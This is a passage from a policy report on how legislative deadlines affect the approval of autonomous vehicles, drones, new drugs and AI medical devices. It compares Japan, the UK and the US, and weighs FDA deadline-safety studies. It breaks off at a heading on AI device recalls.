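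Waymo's own researchers made the comparison. They count the injury crashes the company must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and compare them with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. That estimate comes from police crash records, adjusted upwards because people do not report every minor injury. The 1,026 is therefore also an estimate, and a different adjustment would change it, though no plausible error in the adjustment would eliminate so large a gap. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) calls the results promising but advises caution about the method.

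The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result in July 2026 with less data. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is roughly 64 Waymo crashes, enough for an overall comparison but few once divided by city. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on crashes by human drivers are easy to get, while data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through. The institute does not share Waymo's interest in the result, so the agreement between the two studies is more persuasive than either figure alone.

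Crash rates leave out some of what worries the DMV. They don't include a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody, even if road workers were a few yards away. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence, since at the national rate human drivers would be involved in only about three or four over 271 million miles.

The figures also cannot show whether California's late rules made the cars safer. Waymo ran no driverless service in California before 2018, so there is no earlier period to compare, and nobody can observe how it would have driven under rules adopted on time. Comparing cities does not help much either. The institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). These differences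 probably have more to do with the roads and the local human drivers than with the regulator. Phoenix had the best result, and Arizona had no permit system like California's, while San Francisco had the worst of the three and was where the California DMV had been most active. But San Francisco's streets are much denser than Phoenix's, and Los Angeles had a result close to Phoenix's under the same rules as San Francisco.

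## Japan and the United Kingdom: when the law itself takes effect

In the US cases, legislators ordered an agency to write a rule, and nobody could operate under it until the agency had finished. Japan and the United Kingdom wrote the permission to operate into the statute, along with the approvals an operator needs. The key date is therefore the statute's commencement, the day it takes effect. Japan's parliament gave the government a fixed period to bring its laws on drones and driverless vehicles into force, while the UK Parliament let ministers choose the date, with no deadline.

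### How Japan sets a starting date

A Japanese law normally ends with a clause on when it takes effect. It usually lets the cabinet choose the day, within a stated period that runs from promulgation, the law's official publication. Different parts of one law can have different periods. The 2021 aviation law had a general limit of nine months with listed exceptions, as an extract in *航空法等の一部を改正する法律の施行期日を定める政令案* from the transport ministry (MLIT) shows. The drone provisions were among the exceptions and had a limit of 18 months.

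| Law | Promulgated | Limit | In force | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone registration | June 24, 2020 | 2 years | June 20, 2022 | Under a week |
| Drones out of sight over populated areas | June 11, 2021 | 18 months | December 5, 2022 | Under a week |
| Driverless vehicles | April 27, 2022 | 1 year | April 1, 2023 | Under four weeks |

The cabinet stayed within the limit each time but used nearly all of it. The clause sets no default date, so the law would not take effect automatically if the cabinet failed to choose a date.

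The limits were easier to meet than those Congress sets, because the government had drafted the bills. The officials who proposed each period knew how much work remained and would have to do it. They also had targets older than the laws. According to MLIT's *航空法等の一部改正について* (2021), an outline of the aviation bill, a cabinet strategy of June 2019 had already set fiscal 2022, the year to March 2023, as the goal for drone flights beyond the operator's sight over populated areas. The legal limit probably did little more than confirm the ministry's existing timetable.

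### Drones over populated areas

From December 2015, anyone in Japan who wanted to fly a drone near an airport, above 150 metres, over a densely populated district, at night or out of sight needed the ministry's permission. The ministry handled about 38,000 such requests in fiscal 2019. It did not allow "Level 4" flights, in which a drone flies out of sight over an inhabited area with no observers on the ground.

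The 2021 law created a certificate for the aircraft and a licence for the pilot. According to MLIT's slides *ドローンのレベル４飛行に係る環境整備* (2022), produced a week before the law took effect, an operator who has both, follows the new operating rules and gets the minister's permission can make Level 4 flights. Most other restricted flights need no permission if the operator has the certificate and licence. Operators without them can still apply for permission as before. The ministry hoped to halve case-by-case reviews within five years, and this may affect far more people than Level 4 does.

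The ministry therefore had 18 months to set up aircraft certification, pilot licensing and operating rules, and it also had to bring in the earlier registration law. From June 20, 2022, a day set by the Cabinet of Japan, owners had to register drones of 100 grams or more, and most newly registered drones had to broadcast their identity. Japan thus required identification more than five months before it admitted the riskiest flights, whereas the FAA admitted small commercial drones before requiring identification. Japan exempted drones that were already registered when the law took effect from broadcasting, so police can't identify that older fleet by radio.

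The first Level 4 flight took place on March 24, 2023, when Japan Post delivered a parcel in Okutama, in western Tokyo. That was almost four months after the law took effect on December 5 and a week before the government's target year ended. The law allowed such a flight only after a manufacturer had got a model certified, a pilot had qualified and the minister had approved the flight.

### Driverless vehicles

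Japan's cabinet approved the road traffic bill on March 4, 2022. Its rules on driverless vehicles and delivery robots were to take effect within a year of promulgation, and those on electric scooters within two (Jiji Press, 2022). Scooters had the later deadline although they are simpler machines than driverless buses. The government had promised driverless services by about fiscal 2022 but had made no comparable promise about scooters.

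The police and the cabinet published five sets of implementing rules on December 23, 2022, according to a circular from Ishikawa Prefectural Police (2023). Operators and local police had just over three months to prepare. On March 31, 2023, one day before the law took effect, MLIT issued rules for transport companies that use driverless vehicles. The fixed start date seems to have made the ministries finish their rules, but companies that waited for the final text had no time to act on it.

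Japanese law requires an operator of driverless vehicles to get a permit from the prefectural public safety commission, which oversees the police. The operator must submit a plan and appoint a supervisor to watch the vehicles remotely, using equipment that relays video, sound and position. The operator must also guard against cyberattacks and be ready to send staff to the scene of an accident. The commission can cancel the permit, and an operator that responds badly to an accident can face penalties.

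The law excludes private cars. The government intended it for passenger services on fixed routes in places that are losing population, where older residents have few other ways to get around. The first approved vehicle was typical. According to Jiji Press' *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023), the government cleared an electric cart on March 30, 2023 for the town of Eiheiji, which planned to run three seven-seaters along a path for pedestrians and cyclists under one remote supervisor. The town had run the carts since 2021 with a person ready to take over, and it was still preparing its permit application when the law took effect on April 1.

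Eiheiji's driverless service began in May 2023. That October a cart touched an unattended bicycle, and the operator stopped the service for several months. Nobody was hurt, and the fault affected three slow carts in one town. If Japan had opened city streets to large fleets at the same time, a similar detection fault would have been much more serious.

Japan met both of its legal dates but admitted little at first. The government had chosen this narrow scope before any deadline applied, so haste was not the reason for it. The law also did nothing to bring services into operation. The government wanted them in more than 40 places by about fiscal 2025, and *特定自動運行に係る許可制度の創設について*, an outline of the permit scheme, reproduces an earlier roadmap that expected them to spread nationwide by then. These policy targets were unenforceable and depended on towns finding the money and operators finding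 suitable routes.

### The UK Act with no date

Section 99 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) brings everything except the general provisions into force "on a day appointed by regulations made by the Secretary of State". Ministers can start different provisions on different days or in different areas, and the Act sets no deadline for starting them.

A driverless-taxi company that thinks ministers are too slow therefore has no missed deadline to sue over. In the leading case, from 1995, the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled on a compensation scheme for crime victims that the Home Secretary had never brought into force. The judges would not order him to start it by any particular date, but held that he had to keep the question under review and could not simply defeat what Parliament had passed.

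The important dates have come from announcements, and they have moved both later and earlier. A plan by the previous government had 2025 in its title. When the Act became law, ministers spoke of self-driving vehicles on the road by 2026. The next government planned the full regime for the second half of 2027 but brought one part forward.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 20, 2024 | The Act becomes law, and only its general provisions start |
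| June 2025 | Ministers announce driverless passenger pilots for spring 2026 |
| December 2025 | Ministers publish the first commencement regulations |
| April 23, 2026 | The government lays the passenger permit regulations before Parliament |
| May 15, 2026 | Most of Part 5, on passenger permits, takes effect |
| June 17, 2026 | Consultation opens on the draft safety principles |
| September 9, 2026 | That consultation closes |
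| 2027 | Planned vote in Parliament on the principles |
| Second half of 2027 | Planned start of the full regime |

Lilian Greenwood, then a transport minister, said the early permits would give businesses "the regulatory confidence to invest", according to CiTTi Magazine's *UK to fast-track rollout of driverless passenger services under AV Act*. Lightwood (2026) later told Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that the government would independently assess, monitor and enforce the services' safety.

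Ministers kept their promise to bring the law into effect in spring, doing so on May 15. But according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, they left out section 84, which provides for civil sanctions against operators who break the permit rules. They therefore started the permit scheme before one of the main tools for enforcing it, the same order that caused trouble with drone identification in the US.

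Permits can last up to five years. If an operator applies to renew on time and the decision is late, the old permit stays valid up to the five-year maximum, according to Digital Policy Alert. This is a mild form of deemed approval because it covers only a service the government has already examined.

### A permit nobody has applied for

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. Kersley reported in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026) that they used 12 cars on an app with 45,000 other drivers. The companies had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which by law must have a person in the driver's seat who takes legal responsibility for the journey. Popa noted in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that no operator had completed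 even the first stage of the new permit process in London.

By mid-October, none of the three groups planning driverless services in London (Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and Lyft's Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu) had formally applied, according to Wright's *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (2026). EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that rides still had licensed drivers on November 1.

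One obstacle is that a service resembling a taxi needs the consent of every taxi licensing authority in whose area it may run, according to the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL). Although the government met its own deadline, these services still need consent from TfL, which has promised guidance on how it will decide but has given no date for it.

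TfL has reason to be careful, because it can agree or refuse only once. It does not issue the permit, so it cannot attach conditions, and it has no formal role once the cars are on the street. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls on the government to give TfL the permit power. The committee, part of the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, doubted that safety results from US cities would carry over to London's roads. It also objected that the cars on trial are not wheelchair accessible. In a YouGov survey for the committee, 42% of Londoners opposed introducing robotaxis and 29% favoured it.

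TfL is probably only part of the explanation, since it has not refused anyone. Anonymous sources in the *Financial Times* blamed TfL, but Kersley also points to the limits of the technology and to politics at City Hall. Wright adds that Andy Burnham's government seems less comfortable with the pace than Keir Starmer's was. A company that was ready and confident could have applied to the government in May and pressed TfL to decide.

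### The careful and competent driver

The Act is vague about when it takes effect but unusually firm about how safe the vehicles must be. For the full regime, the UK Parliament created a "self-driving test", which a vehicle passes if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching it in order to intervene. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The minister applies the test for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for central Leeds in daylight and fail for a rural lane at night.

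The minister must write a statement of safety principles to define what counts as safe. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer with them than without. The minister has to consult representatives of the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. The first statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament vote for it, and until then the minister may not authorise any vehicle under the full regime.

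When the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, consulted on the standard, they offered three versions: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Respondents disagreed, so the Commissions left the choice to the government. The British Parliament has since made the choice itself, whereas the proposed US standard for driverless trucks would let the regulator choose between an average driver and a careful one.

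The Department for Transport published the ten draft principles on June 17, 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). They cover traffic law, control of the vehicle, hazards, weather, predictability, other road users and emergency services, among other matters. Where a company compares its system with human drivers, the data must represent sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places.

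The Act would have allowed a standard higher than "careful and competent", and some respondents wanted one. The Department declined, partly because nobody could define or measure a higher standard. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, expected in early 2027, and thought a stricter British rule would delay the cars and any lives they might save. The decision is reasonable if the cars are about as good as Waymo's American results suggest, but the Department concedes that those results come from one company in another country. The insurance study it cites also compares Waymo with the whole driving population, which is a lower standard than the Act's.

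The Department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For years, British trials will be too small to show statistically whether a company has met such a target, and crash figures arrive only after the minister has had to decide. Officials will instead examine how the vehicles behave, much as a driving examiner does. The Department reasons in its consultation that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That is plausible for ordinary driving but less so for rare failures like Cruise's in San Francisco. The check on this reasoning is the annual report on the fleet's performance that the Act requires, which will come after the vehicles are in use.

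Several consultations must come before the first authorisation. The Department took evidence on the principles from June to September 2025, then consulted on the draft text until September 9, 2026. Ministers plan to put the result to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association. The Department still has to consult on how authorisation will work. The Act also requires ministers to consult before making any regulations under it, except those that only bring it into force. The second half of 2027 therefore looks optimistic.

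### Fixing the date or the standard

Japan's parliament set the latest date the law could take effect and the permits an operator needs, and left most of the technical requirements to ministry orders. Under this arrangement, officials who are short of time may write thin requirements. That does not seem to have done much harm in Japan, because the government admitted so little at first and still decides each application.

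The UK fixed the safety standard and who must approve it. Ministers cannot authorise a car that they think is less safe than a careful and competent driver, or authorise any car before Parliament has approved the safety principles. But they can delay as long as they like, and they can start the parts of the Act that do not depend on the standard, as they did with the passenger pilots. These pilots run under Part 5 permits, which do not require the vote, so a driverless taxi could carry Londoners before Parliament has approved the principles. The government's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have written an interim list of behaviours for judging the pilots, adapted from the one examiners use for learner drivers. Parliament has not voted on this list, though it may well be a good one.

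Parliament could have given ministers a deadline for presenting the first statement of safety principles, while keeping the rule that no vehicle can be authorised before the vote on it. Members would then have had to decide on the standard by a known date, and vehicles would have remained unauthorised if the draft was too weak to approve.

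## Drug reviews and federal rulemaking: where the effects of deadlines have been measured

The car and drone cases are too few for statistical analysis. The FDA has approved hundreds of new drugs under review deadlines, so researchers can compare drugs approved just before their deadlines with all the others. Other researchers have studied deadlines for federal rules, but their evidence covers speed and procedure better than safety.

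### The drug review clock

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge companies that apply to sell a new drug. The fees pay for reviewers, and in return the agency promised faster decisions. An application can run to 100,000 pages, and the agency receives 100 to 150 a year, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020).

The FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug runs from the day the company submits its application. According to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, the agency has six months to review a "priority" drug, meaning one for a disease with no satisfactory treatment or one that clearly improves on existing treatments. It had 12 months for other drugs until 1997, when a new law cut that to 10. The agency is supposed to meet the deadline for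 nine out of ten applications, and it can do so by either approving or rejecting the drug.

The FDA's drug review deadlines are promises, not strictly statutory deadlines, because no law requires the agency to meet them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* in 2008. Fees then covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent each year on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Congress has to renew the fee law every few years, so if the FDA kept missing its deadlines, it could lose the money that pays its staff.

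The FDA had repeatedly broken its statutory limit for generic drugs, yet it kept this promise, which had no legal force, for more than a decade. It did so partly because it had extra reviewers, and probably also because its budget was under threat. *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that missed dates later came back "in a pretty big way" and that COVID-19 was only part of the cause.

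Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The deadlines cannot account for the whole drop, since the fees also let the agency hire more staff. Its drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005.

### Approvals bunch before the date

If the FDA approves a standard drug by the end of its tenth month of review, the drug counts towards the nine-in-ten target. After that it is late whether the decision comes in month 11 or month 20, and reviewers have more reason to work on applications whose deadlines are still ahead. Approvals should therefore cluster just before the deadline and drop off afterwards.

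Carpenter and colleagues checked this on 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved that month. The table shows how many times higher that chance was than for a drug at the same stage before the 1992 law.

| Clock | Two months before the date | Month of the date | Two months after |
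|---|---|---|---|
| Priority drugs, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard drugs, 12 months (1993 to 1997) | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard drugs, 10 months (from 1997) | No approvals | 7.8 | 3.8 |

When the deadline moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, the peak moved with it, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak. The bunching was looser under the ten-month deadline, and the estimates cannot reliably distinguish the tenth month from the two that followed.

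Once the deadline has passed, the agency has nothing left to gain by hurrying, so an applicant whose case runs a little late may wait a good deal longer.

### The 2008 study and its correction

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that linked this bunching to later safety problems. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before the deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14% were later withdrawn for safety reasons or had to carry a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

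The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also told an industry conference that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. That is hard to reconcile with the study, in which fewer than a third of the drugs were in the near-deadline group. The two sides may have been using different deadlines. Carpenter's group measured from the first submission, but a company that resubmits a rejected application with more evidence gets a new deadline, so the FDA could approve a drug in month 20 and still be on time.

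That July the journal printed letters from Carpenter and Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist. Carpenter conceded that his team had missed "four or five" black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's list had missed many too. He put his raw data online with a 151-page memo. The corrected figures, for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

That is about 13 drugs against 11. The correction cut the odds ratio between the two groups (odds are the chance of trouble divided by the chance of none) from a little over five to about three and a half. A gap this large would rarely arise by luck alone. But just four or five warnings moved the comparison group from 3% to 5%, and another four would have taken it to nearly 7%.

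### A larger sample, and a rebuttal

The 2012 paper extended the test to 337 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. It counted a drug as near-deadline if approval came in the month of the deadline or the month before. It adjusted for disease, year, priority label, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's past approvals.

| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | Plausible range |
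|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Maker dropped a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors. Withdrawals are so rare that the figure of 6.9 should not be taken literally. Drugs approved near the deadline also had roughly 70% more safety alerts.

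Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and may consult an outside expert committee. Reviewers told government inspectors in 2003 that the deadlines left too little time for both. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before a committee than earlier drugs. It is less certain that near-deadline drugs went before a committee less often than other drugs subject to the same deadlines, because only one of the paper's two models showed a significant difference.

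Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the paper contained clear data errors and left out obvious factors that affect both timing and safety. When they cleaned the data and added those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the economist who had written the FDA's 2008 letter, so the agency's staff were defending its record, while Carpenter was defending his own result. The data include so few withdrawals that both results are believable, and choices about which warnings to count can decide the answer.

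Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, following them for a median of 11.7 years (*JAMA*, 2017). According to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, 32% had at least one safety event after approval. The 123 events comprised 61 black-box warnings, 59 FDA safety notices and three withdrawals. Events were more frequent among drugs approved near the review deadline, and also among biologics, psychiatric drugs and drugs that went through accelerated approval.

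The Downing study is the best reason to think that the association is real, because neither party to the dispute produced it, but it doesn't establish what causes the association.

### Hurried reviews or harder cases

A drug's review may run up to its deadline because the drug is hard to evaluate. If such drugs are also more dangerous, drugs approved near the deadline will have worse safety records even if the deadline itself causes no harm.

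Suppose the FDA approves 1,000 drugs. Of these, 600 are easy to assess, and 5% of them later prove dangerous. The other 400 are hard to assess, and 15% of them later prove dangerous no matter how long reviewers study them. Reviewers finish most of the easy ones early and use all the available time on most of the hard ones.

| Approved | Easy drugs | Hard drugs | Later prove dangerous | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
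| Just before the date | 100 | 300 | 5 + 45 = 50 of 400 | 12.5% |
| At other times | 500 | 100 | 25 + 15 = 40 of 600 | 6.7% |

The near-deadline drugs look almost twice as dangerous, though the clock has done no damage at all.

Sorting like this is unlikely to explain the whole gap in the corrected 2008 figures. At these rates, the FDA would have to approve every hard drug near the date and every easy drug at some other time to produce a gap of 15% against 5%. Less complete sorting would be enough if hard drugs were much riskier than the example assumes, which nobody can rule out.

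The evidence on review speed and safety is mixed. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* reported another of Downing's results, that drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had significantly fewer safety events. If speed itself were dangerous, these drugs should have had the most, so the easy drugs probably do go through quickly. Priority drugs also complicate the comparison because they treat serious illnesses, for which "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable", according to FDA officials quoted by RAPS, a society for people who work in drug and device regulation.

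On the other side, Carpenter and colleagues compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA approved at a similar stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline to rush to meet, and the result held up. This is a better test than comparing early approvals with late ones, because drugs that were hard to evaluate took longer before 1992 too. Its weakness is that the FDA also got better at detecting side effects over those years, so the comparison relies on the researchers' adjustment for time to account for that.

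FDA staff have also asked whether a longer review would help. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that drugs with priority status, or with a boxed warning from the start, were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Most other easily counted facts in the review file did not predict these problems. They concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid such problems with the data they have. That may be true of rare side effects, which only appear after many thousands of people have taken a drug, but it is less convincing for mistakes about doses and warnings, which depend on how carefully reviewers read the data.

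### The same pattern in December

Cohen and colleagues found a similar effect where no formal deadline existed. They collected drug approval dates from the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea, mostly from 1980 to the mid-2010s. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would fall in December. The share was 15% in the US and 21% elsewhere. US approvals were about 45% more common in the last ten days of a month than in the first or second ten days. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the US but not abroad, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the West.

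None of these regulators had a December quota. The FDA counts its yearly output to the end of September, so an official trying to raise that total would rush in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials like to finish pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December drew about 20% more reports of side effects than others in both the US and the EU. Wider use of a drug also produces more reports, but the American result held after adjusting for sales. The December surge makes it easier to test whether harder cases explain the difference. The December drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target, and had not spent unusually long under review. Companies also did not seem to be timing applications to reach tired reviewers at the end of the year, since drugs whose official date fell in December had no more side effects than others. In years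 when an unusually large share of approvals came in December, the drugs approved that month had even more reports.

This is better evidence of haste than the deadline studies offer, but reports of side effects are a rough measure because doctors, patients and manufacturers can submit them without establishing that the drug was to blame. The paper multiplies 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 reports per drug and takes 20% of the total, which gives about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of US reports involve a death, so the estimate is roughly 1,400 deaths a year, or 9,000 under other assumptions. This counts every extra report of a death as a death caused by haste, so even the lower figure could be too high.

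If people rush to finish work by the end of a month even when no law requires it, Congress can't eliminate the rush by repealing deadlines, but it could perhaps spread it out. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11, or checking drugs approved in the December rush once more in January before they go on sale.

### Did the clock do harm overall?

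Drugs approved near their deadlines can have worse safety records even if the 1992 law did not make drugs more dangerous on average. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the law and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. It also found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to get a warning, presumably because rare side effects are easier to spot when more patients take a drug. Drugs that patients are eager for may sell quickly and may also be the ones the FDA tries hardest to review on time, which could make near-deadline drugs look more dangerous than they are.

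The comparison is limited because the deadlines came with fees and new staff, and better reviewing could have hidden some of the harm caused by haste.

Counts of warnings and withdrawals also leave out the people who got a useful drug sooner. Average review time fell by 14 months between 1991 and 2001. If a drug prevents 100 deaths a year, selling it 14 months earlier prevents about 117 more. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net benefit of review deadlines may be positive. Cohen and colleagues also allow that if regulators are normally too cautious, a laxer review could leave patients better off despite the extra side effects. But that would justify a looser standard all year, not just in December or in the tenth month of a review.

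Deadlines may also hurt the drug makers that lobby for them. Early approval brings sales forward, but a withdrawal or a black-box warning can destroy a drug's market, and the deadlines may have reduced public trust in the industry.

### Federal rules

Agencies miss rulemaking deadlines far more often than the FDA missed its drug review deadlines in its good years. According to Mastrodimos, federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. The 1984 hazardous waste law alone set at least 44 deadlines for the EPA. Bertelli and Doherty (2019) write in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that agencies never issue some of the rules Congress orders.

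This makes the effect of deadlines on speed hard to measure. Suppose Congress orders ten rules by a fixed date and the agency finishes six of them in 500 days each, while the other four are still unwritten ten years later. The average for the finished rules is 500 days, which makes the deadline look effective. Such an average would leave out the rule on closing the airspace over refineries and other sites, which is one of the most overdue drone rules.

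Gersen and O'Connell found in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that deadlines influence how long agencies take. They also found that agencies with deadlines more often issue rules before public comment, which may explain part of the effect, since an agency that skips the proposal can look very quick. The public then comments on a rule already in force, when the agency has less reason to change it.

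Congress also doesn't choose its deadlines at random. It may set them for rules that it expects an agency to neglect, in which case rules with deadlines will be slow even if the deadlines speed them up. Or it may set them where it expects cooperation. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of rulemaking speed, argues for something like the second explanation. It finds that when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, its members use deadlines and close oversight to get their rules finished before they lose power. On this view, a deadline is partly a sign that members of Congress intend to keep overseeing the rule.

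The drone laws are a small test of the theory. Of the 2012, 2016, 2018 and 2024 acts, only the October 2018 act was passed under single-party government, and the FAA has still not finished the delivery rule that act required. But the Republicans lost control of the House of Representatives three months after the act became law and nine months before the rule was due, so those who wanted the rule finished quickly had less power to insist on it.

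These studies measure how fast agencies write rules and which steps they leave out, but not whether rules written to a deadline protect people less well. Measuring that would require a count of failures, like the FDA's withdrawals and black-box warnings, but federal rules cover such different subjects that no common measure exists.

### What carries over to autonomous machines

The drug evidence applies most directly to decision limits, where an agency answers one company at a time. FMCSA faces no penalty for missing its limit on truck exemptions, just as the FDA faces none for generic drugs, and FMCSA overran its limit by more than a year on the request from Waymo and Aurora. The drug deadline that did change behaviour came with money for reviewers and put their jobs at risk. If Congress gave NHTSA a year to decide on cars without steering wheels but no money or staff for the work, the drug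 record gives little reason to expect faster decisions.

If a deadline did bind the agency, problems would probably appear in the last weeks of the review, which is when the FDA writes a drug's label. For a robotaxi, the equivalent of the label is the list of conditions attached to its exemption. Congress could protect this stage by stopping the clock once the agency announces a provisional decision, then allowing a short fixed period to settle the conditions.

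Haste may instead push vehicle regulators towards refusal. Cohen and colleagues explain that a hurried drug regulator leans towards approval because the number of new drugs is visible at once, whereas side effects may take years to emerge and are hard to trace to one decision. A driverless car that hits somebody is on the news that evening, so an official at NHTSA or FMCSA who runs out of time has more reason to refuse, and a refusal leaves no accident for researchers to count.

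Drug reviewers also start with more evidence than vehicle regulators do. By the time the review period begins, the company has usually tested its drug on thousands of people in trials that last five to ten years, and most drugs that enter human trials have failed before this point. FMCSA had to judge warning beacons on two limited tests, and much of the evidence on how well a driving system drives comes from letting it drive. A deadline that falls before the evidence exists is a worse problem than one that only shortens the time for reading it. The drug studies cannot show how much worse, because the FDA was rarely in that position.

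Researchers will not be able to repeat the drug studies on cars soon, because reliably detecting even a difference between 15% and 5% would take about 140 decisions in each group, and NHTSA has had only a handful of petitions. Drone programmes involve many more decisions. Japan's transport ministry has handled tens of thousands of flight requests in a single year, and the FAA may soon have to answer thousands of applications to restrict airspace, each within 90 days. If the FAA keeps good records, researchers could see whether its answers cluster around the ninetieth day and whether the hurried ones need correcting more often. The FDA also has review dates for medical devices, some of which now use AI.

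The drug evidence applies less directly to deadlines for rules. A mistaken approval affects one drug, which the FDA can pull or relabel. A mistake in the drone rule, such as a wrong decision about who gives way, would apply to every operator from the day the rule took effect, and the FAA would need another rulemaking to correct it unless it could use emergency powers. Researchers would also have no comparison group of drones flying under a version of the rule written more slowly.

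## Deadlines for admitting AI: medical devices now, other systems as proposed

Companies can sell most AI software, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants, without asking a regulator first, so legislatures have had little reason to set deadlines for approving it. Medical software is the main exception in the US. The FDA has to clear most software that reads scans or helps to diagnose disease before a company may sell it, and the agency has 90 days by law to answer.

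### Clearance by comparison

Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a similar device already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA checks that the two have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness, and supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

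Suppose a company has written software that marks possible bleeding on brain scans, and another firm already sells a program that does this. The company can run its software on old scans that radiologists have labelled and compare its error rate with the other program's. Reviewers then have to judge whether the new product is about as good as the old one. NHTSA had a much larger question to answer about Zoox, which is probably part of why it needed 343 days.

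The weakness is that the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a third device, and none of the three need have been tested on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the procedure does not require prospective tests on patients.

The 90-day limit is also less strict than it looks. Device makers pay fees towards the reviews, as drug makers do, and the FDA's agreed target counts only the days when the file is with the agency, excluding time the company spends answering questions. If the limit passes without an answer, the device does not count as cleared, and the maker must keep waiting.

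The FDA's public list of AI devices now has 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). IntuitionLabs' vendor guide, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), dates that count to September 4, 2026, and puts radiology's share at 76%. In an earlier version of the list, 1,195 of 1,247 devices, or 96%, had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The time limit has not kept AI out of American hospitals, as the agency authorised ten AI devices in the decade after 1995 and 253 in 2024 alone.

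### Recalls among the AI devices

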